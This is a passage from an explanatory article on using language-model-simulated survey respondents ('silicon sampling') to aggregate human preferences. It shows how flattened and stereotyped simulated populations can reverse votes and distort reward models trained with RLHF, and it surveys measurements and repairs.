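# What happens when simulated people with flattened opinions are used to aggregate human preferences

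## Simulated people and the procedures that use their answers

A simulated population is a set of answers that a language model writes as if each came from a different person, used in place of answers from real people. Political scientists named the technique "silicon sampling" in 2022, and pollsters and market researchers now sell it under labels such as "synthetic respondents" and "digital twins". It also attracts companies that build AI assistants, because training an assistant takes many judgements about which of two responses is better, and a model can supply them far more cheaply than people can.

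Simulated groups usually disagree among themselves less than real groups do. Flattening is the general term for this loss of variation, and how much it matters depends on how the answers are used. It is often acceptable to a soft-drink maker that wants to know whether cola or cherry is more popular, but a procedure that turns the answers into one decision for everybody may produce the wrong decision.

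### From a description to a recorded answer

To simulate a survey, a researcher writes a persona (a description of the person the model is to answer as), adds a question, runs the model and records the answer. Repeating this with a few thousand personas produces a table that looks like the results of any other survey.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, named the method and ran its first large trial. They used GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and wrote a first-person backstory for each real participant in several US surveys. One backstory describes a young, white, upper-class man who is conservative and a strong Republican. It ends with the start of a list of four words describing people who support the Democratic Party. GPT-3 continued with "Liberal", "Socialist", "Communist" and "Atheist", and a script extracted and stored the four words.

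A little probability explains what the method needs in order to work. Write $V$ for an answer and $B$ for a backstory. The share of a population that gives answer $V$ is

$$P(V)=\sum_B P(V\mid B)\,P(B).$$

The researcher controls $P(B)$, the mix of backstories. Drawing them from a representative survey gives the sample the right proportions of old people, poor people and Republicans, even though the internet text behind the model has the wrong ones. The model alone supplies $P(V\mid B)$, the spread of answers among people who share a backstory. Argyle and colleagues say the method works only if the model gets that spread right. Weighting the personas more carefully or making them more varied does not fix an error there. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) points out that diverse personas do not guarantee diverse answers.

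Current versions put much more into the persona. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes a test in which the American polling organisation built a "digital twin" of each of several thousand members of its survey panel. Each persona contained the panelist's demographics, income, religious attendance and past votes, then 71 answers from an earlier political survey, then a short "expert reflection" on the person by a second model. Claude Opus 4.6 took the survey one question at a time, and the software added each answer to the prompt so that later answers could be consistent with earlier ones. The twin answered in Spanish if the panelist had.

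This leaves a lot to the researcher's discretion. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines four choices: the model, its temperature (how much randomness goes into each word) or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic detail, and how rating-scale questions are presented to the model. Two teams using the same personas and questions can therefore produce different simulated populations.

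### Why people use them, and who does

Simulated people are appealing mostly because they are cheaper and faster to survey than real ones. The political scientist James Bisbee says in Mother Jones' *Polling has an AI respondent problem* (2026) that accurate polling gets harder and more expensive every year, particularly online, where researchers have to filter out bots and account for hard-to-reach groups. In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) add the bias that arises when some kinds of people decline to respond. Secrecy is another attraction. Key (2026) reports in *It's kind of like magic* that businesses already use synthetic audiences to test ideas they do not want leaked, and she wonders why ministers would not do the same.

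Simulation can still be expensive. Pew Research Center ran simulated twins for only 6,700 of the 8,512 people in its January 2026 survey because of what the model cost to run. The argument that simulation helps with hard-to-reach groups looks like the weakest one in its favour. A simulator will always produce an answer for a group that nobody managed to interview, but checking that answer would require the missing interviews. Mother Jones cites work by the AI researcher Angelina Wang, who found that simulated members of marginalised groups resemble those groups as outsiders see them.

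Companies nevertheless sell simulated respondents, including Qualtrics, a long-established survey company, and newer firms such as Synthetic Users. YouGov bought the synthetic-response firm Yabble in 2024 and now advertises its own digital twins (YouGov, 2026). In July 2026 the start-up Simile raised $200 million at a valuation of $2 billion, according to *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* (Dina, 2026). Simile also has a partnership with Gallup to simulate public answers to policy questions, according to Mediafax's *Un startup din Silicon Valley vrea să înlocuiască sondajele de opinie*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

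The best-known political case dates from March 2026, when the news site Axios cited a finding that most people trust their doctors and nurses. The figure came from Aaru, a New York start-up that had polled a simulation instead of people. Axios did not disclose this at first and later added an editor's note and a clarification, according to an opinion piece in The Straits Times, *It’s called ‘silicon sampling’ and it’s going to ruin public opinion polling*. There is less evidence of use in government. Key relays a 2025 report in the Spectator that Morgan McSweeney, then chief of staff in Downing Street, was experimenting with synthetic voters, but this does not show that any policy depended on them. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) has simulated adults with different skills evaluate Canada's national AI strategy, but only as an academic exercise.

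People who publish evidence for or against this approach often have a product to sell. PyMC Labs, working with Colgate-Palmolive, had a model write free-text reactions to new products, then placed each text on a rating scale by its similarity to reference statements. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports that over 57 product surveys, the method reproduced the human ranking of the products about 90% as reliably as people reproduce it themselves. *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports a less favorable result and comes from Verasight, which sells access to human panels. Across 14 races, synthetic data had a root-mean-square error of 8.3 points on the margin between the two parties, compared with 6.4 for same-day polling averages. The two results are compatible because an election margin is more sensitive to error than a ranking of products.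 The ranking can stay accurate despite considerable error about individual buyers, as long as the error affects all the products similarly.

Pew Research Center rules out synthetic public opinion in its surveys (Deane, 2026, *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*).

### Three practices under one name

"Simulation" covers three practices, and evidence about one of them often turns up in defence of another.

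A researcher can invent people from demographics, such as "a 40-year-old Hispanic man." Since this persona doesn't represent a specific person, no individual can contradict its answers. The sensible test is to compare the distribution of a thousand such answers with that of the group's real answers. Argyle and colleagues claimed only this group-level fidelity, and said it does not imply an ability to simulate a specific individual.

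Predicting a known person's answers from their own words or past answers is a different task, because a right answer exists. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, interviewed 1,052 US adults for about two hours each and surveyed them. (Park later founded Simile.) The model received each participant's material without the target question, and the researchers compared its answer with the participant's. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5. Given both interviews and surveys, the model matched participants' answers on 72.8% of items from the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire. When asked again two weeks later, participants matched their own first answers 79.5% of the time.

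The figure was 60.4% with demographics alone. A rule that gives every participant the most common answer in the sample, without using a language model, scored 59.3%. The rule has a somewhat unfair advantage, because finding the most common answer requires the real answers. Even so, demographic personas were hardly better at telling participants apart than this rule, which treats them all as the same person.

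Anthis and colleagues and *Conditional Endorsement* both cite a much-quoted earlier result from the same 1,052 people, in which simulations predicted their answers 85% as well as their own repeat answers did. Those simulations used the interviews, so the result is weak evidence about personas built from a census table. The scale is also generous, because on the current numbers, always guessing the most common answer already reaches about 75% of the participants' own consistency (59.3 divided by 79.5).

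Researchers can also predict known people's answers by adjusting a model's weights rather than relying on the prompt. *Aplaud* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) first trains a model on everybody's survey answers and then fits a small correction to its weights for each person. The method is meant for organisations that want to ask a new question of past respondents who are no longer available or have lost patience. Pew Research Center's digital twins also count as predictions of known people, since each twin has a real counterpart, although Pew mostly reports their answers as group percentages.

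In the remaining practice, a developer shows a model a question and two candidate responses, without giving it a persona, and asks which response is better. Anthis and colleagues exclude this kind of annotation from their definition of social simulation, presumably because the label doesn't represent anyone in particular. A thousand such labels are repeated judgments from the same model. When simulated people all lean towards the model's default answer, whatever their personas, this is called a default shift. Without personas, there is no population for the answers to shift away from, so the developer collects only the model's default answers.

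### Where the answers go

An aggregation rule is any procedure that turns many people's preferences into one result. Several such rules can take simulated answers as input, and three of them matter most for AI.

One such procedure is fitting a reward model. Assistants are usually trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which raters compare pairs of responses and a second model, the reward model, learns to give each response a score that accounts for the raters' choices. The assistant is then trained to produce high-scoring responses. Personas can replace the raters without changing the other steps. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, observe that methods of this family assume an "average" human preference and treat variation between people as noise.

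Answers can also go into a constitution, a written list of principles that developers use to train or judge an AI system's behaviour. Members of the public, real or simulated, can propose principles and vote on one another's proposals. The last procedure is a simple vote, in which each persona casts a ballot on a policy or a response.

### The care home

One example can show how the error affects all of these procedures. Someone asks an AI assistant whether to move an ageing parent into a care home. Answer A puts the asker's own needs first, and answer B puts the duty to the parent first. The developers want to know which answer the public prefers. The public consists of 1,000 people. Of the 700 in group M, 55% prefer A, and of the 300 in group N, 20% do.

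Suppose the developers ask a simulator instead, and the simulator gives every persona its group's commonest answer.

| | Really prefer A | Really prefer B | Simulated A | Simulated B | People misreported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group M (700) | 385 | 315 | 700 | 0 | 315 |
| Group N (300) | 60 | 240 | 0 | 300 | 60 |
| Everyone (1,000) | 445 | 555 | 700 | 300 | 375 |

Among real people B wins by 555 to 445, but in the simulation A wins by 700 to 300. The simulator gets the size and majority view of each group right, but assigns the wrong preference to 375 people. These errors do not cancel, because group M is large and closely divided. The simulator counts 315 supporters of B in group M as supporters of A, but only 60 supporters of A in group N as supporters of B.

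The table shows two kinds of damage. The first is within-group narrowing, where simulated members of each group answer more alike than real members do. The second is over-determination, the measurable form of stereotyping, where group membership predicts simulated answers perfectly but real answers poorly, and in group M barely better than a coin toss. To see a third kind, suppose that 40 people, some in each group, would rather the assistant gave no advice at all on such a matter. They are a scattered minority, meaning that they share a view but no persona attribute identifies them, so a simulator that works from group labels cannot find them.

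This simulator is deliberately extreme, but it exaggerates a real tendency. Actual models usually leave some disagreement inside a group, and they have faults that the example leaves out, such as default shift. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a model asked 200 times for a single outcome gave the same one every time, though it could describe the correct 70/30 split when asked for the whole distribution at once. In Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), 86% of simulated Democrats and Democratic leaners called billionaires bad for the country, compared with 45% of real ones.

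The example also shows why it helps to distinguish group simulation from individual prediction. The extreme simulator predicts the answers of 625 out of 1,000 people correctly. A simulator with the correct spread in each group, which assigns A at random to 55% of the M personas and 20% of the N personas, would match only about 558 individuals, but it would get the vote right, apart from sampling noise. A developer who chose between the two on individual accuracy would pick the extreme simulator, which reverses the result of the vote.

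### Three meanings of pluralism

Pluralistic alignment is the aim of making AI systems reflect the range of human values instead of one averaged preference. Sorensen and colleagues split it into three forms, each with different requirements for an answer about the care home.

A model has Overton pluralism if it presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the political science term for the range of policies the public will consider. In the paper's notation, a question $x$ has a window $W(x)$ containing every answer supported by suggestive though inconclusive evidence or by significant parts of the population, and the model's output should equal $W(x)$. Here, one response would present the cases for both the asker's needs and the duty to the parent. Someone still has to decide which answers are reasonable, and a badly drawn window gives fringe views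 the same standing as common ones.

Steerable pluralism means that the model faithfully takes on a view when asked to. A user who wants advice from a tradition that stresses duty to parents should get something like B, in a form that people of that tradition would recognise. A persona prompt relies on this ability. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broadly defined attributes invite stereotyping, and "group N" is a very broad attribute.

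Under distributional pluralism, a model should give each answer as often as the reference population does. Over many runs, an assistant matched to the 1,000 people would give A 44.5% of the time and B 55.5%. A faithful match would also reproduce harmful opinions in proportion to how common they are, and it is unclear which population a general-purpose assistant with users everywhere should match.

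A simulated population used in a vote needs the distributional form, which the care-home simulator lacks. It does passably on the other two forms, since both answers appear in its output and each group has a recognisable voice. The failure shows only when its 70% for A is compared with the real 44.5%, which requires answers from real people.

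## Measuring what a simulated population has lost

A developer who has real answers to a few questions can ask the simulated population the same questions and compare the answers before aggregating anything. Early critics compared the total spread of answers. According to *Answering the persona, not the person*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues warned in 2024 that simulated survey answers varied too little and changed with the prompt's wording and the timing of the run. In 2025 Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson argued that language models misrepresent identity groups and flatten them.

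The total spread of opinions is a poor measure of what a simulated population has lost. A simulation can keep most of its variation and still lose nearly all the disagreement that decides a vote, so newer studies measure where the variation occurs.

### Within groups and between groups

Take the care-home question again and score a preference for A as 1 and a preference for B as 0. If group $g$ makes up a share $w_g$ of the population, with mean answer $\bar y_g$ and variance $s_g^2$, the total variance splits into two parts:

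$$\sigma^2=\underbrace{\sum_g w_g\,s_g^2}_{\text{within groups}}+\underbrace{\sum_g w_g(\bar y_g-\bar y)^2}_{\text{between groups}}$$

Eta-squared ($\eta^2$) is the between-group variance divided by the total variance. It is 0 when knowing someone's group doesn't help predict their answer, and 1 when their group determines their answer.

When a share $p$ of a group prefers A, the variance within that group is $p(1-p)$. This is $0.55\times0.45=0.2475$ for group M and $0.20\times0.80=0.16$ for group N, with an average of 0.221 when weighted by group size. The variance between groups is $0.7(0.55-0.445)^2+0.3(0.20-0.445)^2=0.026$, where 0.445 is the share of the whole population that prefers A. The total variance is 0.247. Eta-squared, the between-group variance divided by the total, is about 0.10, so group membership accounts for about a tenth of the variation in what people want.

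The simulator that gives every persona its group's most common answer has no within-group variance. Its total variance therefore equals its between-group variance, $0.7(1-0.7)^2+0.3(0-0.7)^2=0.21$, and eta-squared is 1.0. Total variance has fallen only 15%, from 0.247 to 0.21. The simulation has erased every disagreement inside both groups and reversed the vote, but someone who checked only total variance might reasonably call it slightly too uniform and keep using it.

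Eta-squared also has a limitation. Because it is a ratio, the same increase can come from less disagreement within groups or from more distance between them. Suppose two groups of equal size answer on a ten-point scale, with means of 5 and 6 and a standard deviation of 2 in each group. Eta-squared is about 0.06. It rises to 0.5 if the means stay the same and the standard deviation shrinks to 0.5. It also rises to 0.5 if the standard deviation stays at 2 and the means move to 3.5 and 7.5. On a yes-or-no question, both changes usually happen together, because pushing a group towards unanimity also tends to push it away from other groups.

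### Group labels that predict too much

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, used this to test real models. They took ten questions from the General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, covering 63 countries in the latter. Four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3) answered as about 100 respondents per question. The personas included only demographics and, for the Americans, political views and party. Each model answered once by picking a single option and once by giving a probability for every option.

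Most earlier studies did not compare language models with predictors that use no language model. The simplest useful predictor of this kind is a lookup table, which finds real people with the same demographics and predicts their most common answer. Chen and colleagues built one from half of the respondents and tested it on the other half. On the American questions it was right 58.9% of the time, and the best language model only matched it. A logistic regression reached 62.2%. On the World Values Survey, the table scored 38.8%, while the models scored between 17.0% and 24.9% when asked for a single answer.

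This result is worse than it may look. The lookup table works just like the extreme simulator in the care-home example, which guessed individuals well but got the vote wrong. The language models also rely too heavily on categories, but without the accuracy that should come with it, so at least part of what they have learned about the categories must be wrong.

To measure the leaning, Chen and colleagues define a stereotyping index,

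$$\Delta\eta^2=\eta^2_{\text{model}}-\eta^2_{\text{human}},$$

which is positive when group membership predicts simulated answers better than real ones. In the care-home example it is about 0.90. Real models come nowhere near that on a typical question. Leaving out runs in which a model often failed to give a usable answer, the median index lay between about 0.03 and 0.14. Particular questions were far worse. Political views explain about 10% of the real variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, and 60% to 69% of the simulated variation. For confidence in banks the real figure is 1.5% and the simulated one reaches 67%.

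The medians need some care because Chen and colleagues computed the human values from the full surveys and the simulated values from a much smaller sample, and small samples inflate eta-squared. With $n$ answers in $k$ groups, eta-squared averages $(k-1)/(n-1)$ even if the answers have nothing to do with the groups. For 100 answers in seven political categories that is 0.06, about the size of a typical index. The bootstrap intervals do not remove this bias. This bias can't explain the 67% figure for banks, but it could explain a good part of the smaller gaps, so a repeat of the test should use human and simulated samples of equal size.

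The simulated totals were close to the human ones. Chen and colleagues compared overall answer distributions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. When the models gave probabilities, the divergence on the American questions was between 0.011 and 0.023. Errors about different groups can cancel in a total, so a simulation can produce a near-human total while badly misrepresenting what each group thinks. Whether the errors cancel is a matter of luck, and in the care-home example they don't.

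The distortion appears when someone uses the simulation to compare groups. For each question and demographic attribute, Chen and colleagues looked for the group that leans furthest towards one end of the scale, as a marketing team would when choosing whom to target. Sonnet 4.6, giving single answers, picked the wrong group in 50% of American cases and 72% of World Values Survey cases. The problem is less serious than these rates suggest, because confusing two nearly tied groups matters little and one of the attributes, country, has many groups to choose from. Sonnet made a more serious error by inventing divisions between groups. In 28% of the World Values Survey comparisons, real groups differed by at most ten percentage points while Sonnet's differed by at least 25. On whether government or individuals should provide for people, real respondents with different levels of education differed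 by less than five points, while the simulated ones differed by 74.

### One simulated respondent for each real one

A much larger test avoids the sampling problem. For *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès took 14,000 people from the European Social Survey, 500 in each of 28 countries, and built a persona from each. Each persona had 31 attributes: the person's country, nine facts about their life such as age, health and household income, and their ratings of 21 values such as following traditions or caring for nature. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered, as these personas, 15 questions that the real people had also answered, on subjects such as trust, politics, immigration and religion.

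With 31 attributes there is no single grouping from which to compute eta-squared. Its natural extension is $R^2$, the share of variance that a regression on all the attributes can predict. Suchecki and Florès predicted each person's answer from a regression fitted without that person, which guards against small-sample inflation. They then expressed the result in units of human variance:

$$\text{persona-explained variance}=R^2\times\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{simulated answers})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{human answers})}$$

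The figure was 0.192 for real people, 0.617 for Gemini and 0.468 for GPT-5-mini, so the persona produced two to three times as much variation in the simulated answers as the same facts explain in real ones. The remaining 0.808 of human variance comes from everything else about a person, such as their history, their mood or an odd conviction. The corresponding remainder was 0.255 for Gemini and 0.147 for GPT-5-mini.

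Over-determination did not always make the answers less varied overall. On whether obedience is the most important value for children to learn, the persona alone produced about 1.2 times as much variation as real people show in total. Simulated rule-followers and free spirits moved to opposite ends of the scale, unlike their real counterparts. A test that only checks for missing variance would not detect this problem.

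Simulated answers to different questions also hang together too tightly. To measure this, Suchecki and Florès took the table of correlations among the 15 answers and computed its participation ratio from the table's eigenvalues $\lambda_k$:

$$PR=\frac{\left(\sum_k\lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k\lambda_k^2}$$

The measure counts roughly how many independent directions of opinion a population has. Fifteen unrelated questions would give a score of 15, and if one attitude determined every answer, the score would be 1. Real respondents scored 9.67, those simulated by Gemini 5.03, and those simulated by GPT-5-mini 5.31. The simulated populations lose people with unusual combinations of views, such as a devout believer who distrusts authority and worries about the climate. This matters for any procedure that looks for principles on which otherwise opposed people agree, because that agreement depends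 on such combinations.

Running each persona several times restores little of the lost variation. Suchecki and Florès asked GPT-5-mini the same questions three times for each of 1,000 personas, and the answers varied between runs only 12% as much as they do among real people with the same attributes. It is also a different kind of variation, because a person who dissents from their group generally keeps dissenting, while the model's dissent disappears on the next run.

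Most of the disagreement inside groups seems to consist of opinions that people actually hold, rather than noise in survey answers. Some noise is inevitable, because respondents misread questions, tick the wrong box or have no real opinion, and a simulator that omitted only this noise would lose nothing of value. But *Answering the persona, not the person* calculates that more than three-quarters of the variation in a typical human answer would have to be noise for measurement error to close the gap with GPT-5-mini, which suggests that noise is only a small part of why people look unpredictable. More direct evidence comes from an American panel that answered the same policy questions twice, ten days apart. People crossed from one side of the scale to the other only 8.1% of the time, according to Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM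 Survey Simulation*.

### Flattened groups and caricatured groups

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson describe flattening, in which simulated members of the same group differ too little from each other. Chen and colleagues say they find "the opposite", but the exaggeration they report is in the differences between groups. The two findings are compatible, and a simulation can make both errors at once, as the care-home simulator does.

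Bang and colleagues measured the two errors in the same data. They gave models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents to American political surveys, then compared the simulated Democrats and Republicans with the real ones. The table gives their results for 14 policy questions as multiples of the human value, so a faithful simulation would score 1 in every cell.

| Model | Spread within parties | Gap between parties | Share of variance explained by party |
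|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.91 | 1.84 | 3.18 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.56 | 1.76 | 4.30 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.41 | 2.23 | 7.56 |

Every model reduced the spread within parties and widened the gap between them, but by different amounts. Qwen kept nine-tenths of the spread and still nearly doubled the gap, while GPT-6.1-Sol lost more than half of the spread while also widening the gap. To account for the small-sample problem, Bang and colleagues also compared two groups of real people of the same size. In that comparison, the share of variance explained by party was 1.01 to 1.20 times the human value, so chance explains very little of the results in the table.

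Some evidence suggests that models don't always exaggerate differences between groups. Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, used two American surveys, one about economic inequality and one about national identity. They gave eleven open-weight models a 15-field demographic profile of each respondent and eight of that person's earlier answers. In the typical model, differences between groups were only about a fifth as large as the real ones. For example, White respondents were 20 percentage points more likely than Black respondents to say that reducing inequality should not be a federal priority, but seven of the eleven models put the two groups within five points of each other. Some differences were reversed. Roman Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government has no responsibility for providing adequate income in retirement, but in seven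 models atheists were more likely to say this.

The way each study picks its comparisons may explain part of the conflict. Wang and colleagues counted only pairs of groups whose real answers differ by at least five points. The most striking cases in Chen and colleagues' data are questions on which real groups hardly differ. A simulator whose group differences are mostly unrelated to the real ones will appear to understate differences on the first kind of question and exaggerate them on the second. This is an inference from the two designs, and neither team tested it. It can't be the whole explanation, because the party gaps that Bang and colleagues found are averages over all the questions in a survey.

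Accuracy also depends on the subject. The typical model in *Necessary for What?* reproduced 76% of real differences in circumstances, such as savings and debts, but only 22% of differences in attitudes. Differences by religion and ethnic origin were reproduced least well. Suchecki and Florès found that the same model can exaggerate some differences and understate others. Gemini made the differences between personas about twice as large as real ones on whether most people can be trusted, but about a quarter as large on interest in politics. So the loss of disagreement within groups seems fairly general, but the distance between groups can be too large, too small or reversed, and has to be checked for each attribute and question.

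Even when a simulated group difference is the right size, the model may have produced it from the demographics in the prompt rather than from people's earlier answers. Wang and colleagues tested this by shuffling the profiles, so that the model saw one person's earlier answers next to a stranger's demographics. Simulated answers to the inequality survey reproduced 36% of the real group differences when grouped by the demographics in the prompt, but only 12% when grouped by the respondents' actual demographics. In reality, people with household incomes above \$100,000 are 45 percentage points more likely to own stocks, bonds or mutual funds outside a retirement account than people earning \$30,000 to \$50,000. In the typical model, this gap was 51 points when answers were grouped by the incomes shown and 2 points when they were grouped by actual incomes. Vendors often validate synthetic panels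 by showing that they reproduce known group differences, but a simulator can pass much of that test by using the stated demographics and ignoring the person's earlier answers.

### A shift that moves everyone

Neither the spread within groups nor the distance between them reveals a default shift. Suppose a simulator of the care-home public overstates support for A by ten points in both groups, so that 65% of group M and 30% of group N choose it. Within-group variance rises only from 0.221 to 0.222, while the between-group part stays at 0.026 and eta-squared at 0.10. The simulation is almost perfect by every measure described so far, but A wins by 545 to 455 when it lost among the real people.

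Suchecki and Florès measured such shifts by subtracting the average human answer from the average simulated one and dividing by the human standard deviation. Over 15 questions, the average size of the shift was 0.44 standard deviations for Gemini and 0.50 for GPT-5-mini. In the care-home example the standard deviation is about 0.5, so the ten-point lean that reverses the vote is a shift of only 0.2 standard deviations. That is enough because the real 1,000 people are closely divided, and reversing a more lopsided vote would take a larger shift.

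Compared with real Europeans, both models' simulated Europeans were more interested in politics, felt more personal responsibility for climate change, wanted more redistribution and placed less value on teaching children obedience. A fifth of the real respondents said they were not at all interested in politics, compared with about one in a thousand simulated respondents. If developers built an assistant to suit the simulated public, their data would include almost nobody with no interest in politics.

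The direction of a shift is hard to predict. On whether most people can be trusted, Gemini's respondents were 0.56 standard deviations too suspicious and GPT-5-mini's were 0.49 too trusting, so switching models would reverse the error. On satisfaction with life, neither model was off by more than a tenth of a standard deviation. *Answering the persona, not the person* summarises work by Boelaert and colleagues (2025), who named this pattern "machine bias", meaning a strong lean on any one topic that changes direction unpredictably from topic to topic. An accurate result on one question therefore doesn't remove the need to check the next. Researchers can subtract a shift once they have measured it, but measuring it requires human answers to the same question.

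### Repairs to the simulator

The easiest repair is to ask the model for a distribution, meaning how likely each answer is among people with a given profile, instead of having it answer as one person. Models can often describe a split that they fail to reproduce when sampled one answer at a time. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, asking for a distribution cut the divergence from the real American totals from 0.056–0.090 to 0.011–0.023. It didn't reliably reduce stereotyping. Sonnet's median index on the American questions rose from 0.081 to 0.104, while that of the larger Llama model on the World Values Survey fell from 0.136 to 0.054. Weaker models also often gave unusable output in this format. On the World Values Survey, the smallest Llama model did so 85% of the time and Haiku 40%.

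Distributions for separate questions also don't show which answers belong to the same person. In *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, Huang, Li and Shao (2026) trained models on survey data one question at a time and checked Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how consistently people answer related questions. The simulated totals for each question were close to the real ones, but on new topics in the European Social Survey, alpha differed from its human value by 0.36 on average. The simulated people's answers were too inconsistent, which is the opposite of the fault that Suchecki and Florès found.

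Huang and colleagues' remedy uses two models. One learns how often each answer occurs, and the other learns from complete questionnaires which answers go together. The second model then generates whole questionnaires, and a final step reweights them until their totals match the first model's. The error in alpha fell to 0.08 with no loss of accuracy on single questions, and training on 1,000 real respondents was enough for a similar gain. The method is promising for developers who already have complete questionnaires from the right population, but it doesn't help those who hoped to avoid collecting them.

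The fix vendors mention most is richer personas. The experiment with two-hour interviews showed that details from a real person help predict that person's answers, but it is much less clear that they restore the disagreement among people whose profiles look alike. Suchecki and Florès gave their models 21 of each person's own value ratings, and the models relied heavily on whichever rating was closest in meaning to the question. On personal responsibility for climate change, the rating for "caring for nature" accounted for 62% of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers. Among real people it accounted for 25%, and country mattered more. Removing the three most influential attributes made GPT-5-mini's answers less varied, and the share going to the most popular option rose from 45% to 55%.

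Detail that a model invents is even worse. Wang and colleagues tested ready-made synthetic personas that match American census statistics. When they expanded the personas from four fields to nine, including an exact age, an occupation and a city, the errors in population estimates rose above those of the same models with no profile at all.

Other researchers try to make the personas less rigid by raising the temperature, telling the model that real people often depart from their party's line, or adding a life story. All three weaken the correlation between answers to unrelated questions. Bang and colleagues checked whether the simulated people gave the same answers when asked again. With Qwen, these remedies reached only 33% to 59% of human consistency, and simulated respondents switched sides about twice as often as the real panel had over ten days. The correlations had weakened because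 the models were answering more randomly. When Bang and colleagues forced the same personas to answer consistently, the excess correlation came back.

The paper's proposed fix is to make personas differ from each other in lasting ways. A latent-predisposition persona starts with the usual demographics and party. The researcher then draws three more traits at random: how closely the persona follows politics, how much it cares about each of six broad values, and on which issues it departs from its party. Personas that follow politics closely never depart from the party line, while those that rarely follow it often do, in keeping with long-standing research on voters. For example, a persona might be a Republican who pays little attention to politics and is noticeably more liberal than other Republicans on climate. Finally, the researcher sharpens each persona's probabilities so that it answers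 consistently, and adjusts the answers until the percentages within each party match those of a real survey.

Among methods tuned to the same near-human consistency, these personas came closest to the real correlations between questions on all three surveys with both open models. On the main survey with Qwen, their error was 1.65, compared with 2.15 for the best competing method and 1.10 for a second sample of real people. Adding hobbies and daily routines of the same length didn't produce the gain, so it comes from the political content of the traits, not from the longer prompt. The method did less well on GPT-6.1-Sol, which doesn't expose the probabilities that the sharpening step needs. On that model, it beat the alternatives when the researchers matched only the overall percentages. When they matched percentages within each party, it lost to one alternative, with an error of 2.22 against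 1.91.

The matching step is the main obstacle to using the personas for aggregation, because it uses human percentages for the same questions the personas answer. A developer who had those percentages for the care-home question would already know that B wins and would not need a simulated vote. For a new question, the random traits can produce some disagreement within group M, but nothing ensures that the amount is right, and the simulated dissenters do not correspond to actual people. The personas are more useful for studying how views combine when the totals are already known.

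The remaining option is to wait for larger models, but the evidence that this would help is mixed. Sonnet had a higher median stereotyping index than the smaller Haiku in both of Chen and colleagues' surveys. GPT-6.1-Sol, the most capable model that Bang and colleagues tried, was the most extreme on every measure in their diagnosis, but they ran it on only one survey and had it answer all of a persona's questions in a single call, which may have made its answers more uniform. Wang and colleagues found that the larger version in each of five model families reproduced more of the real group differences on inequality, by 6 to 18 percentage points. Their best models still reproduced only about 60%, while a plain regression fitted to human answers reproduced 82%. Greater capability may improve a model's accuracy about groups without improving how well it represents the people who don't fit them.

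### What to measure before aggregating

All of these checks need some real answers, ideally to questions close to the one that the simulated population will decide.

- Eta-squared for real and simulated answers, computed on samples of equal size. A higher simulated value means that group labels settle too much. If the answers go on to train a reward model, it will have little evidence of disagreement inside groups.
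- The spread inside each group and the distance between each pair of groups, kept apart. Too little spread warns that minorities within groups are disappearing. A distance that is too large, too small or reversed warns against reading any conflict or consensus between groups off the simulation.
- The overall share choosing each answer. A difference from the real share points to a default shift, which can reverse a close vote while every measure of spread looks normal.
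- Correlations among one respondent's answers to different questions. If they are too strong, unusual combinations of views are missing. If they are too weak, the simulator is treating each question as though a different person were answering.
- Consistency when the same personas answer twice, set against people who did the same. Low consistency means that the apparent diversity is mostly noise.
- Group differences after shuffling the profiles. If they follow the shuffled label, the simulator is answering for the label, and its success on familiar group differences says little about the people in those groups.

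## Training a reward model on simulated raters

Suppose the developers in the care-home example sample candidate responses from the model they are training and have the simulated public compare them. They then fit a reward model to these comparisons and train the assistant on its scores. Neither step can correct a wrong vote share, and the second can make the error much larger.

### Fitting a reward to the votes

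Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If responses A and B have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma(r_A-r_B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

When A and B have equal rewards, A has a 50% chance of being preferred, and that chance approaches 100% as A's reward rises further above B's. The chance depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 5 to both doesn't change it.

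Write $\Delta$ for the gap $r_A-r_B$ and $p$ for the share of raters who chose A. Fitting the model means finding the gap that makes the recorded choices most probable, which is the same as minimising the average loss

$$L(\Delta)=-p\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-p)\log\bigl(1-\sigma(\Delta)\bigr).$$

The slope of this loss is $\sigma(\Delta)-p$. It is zero when $\sigma(\Delta)=p$, and solving for the gap gives

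$$\Delta=\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The fitted reward gap is therefore the log-odds of the vote share. Among the 1,000 real people, 445 prefer A and 555 prefer B, so the gap is $\log(445/555)=-0.22$ and B scores slightly higher. In the simulation, 700 prefer A and 300 prefer B, so the gap is $\log(700/300)=+0.85$, which has the opposite sign and is almost four times as large in magnitude.

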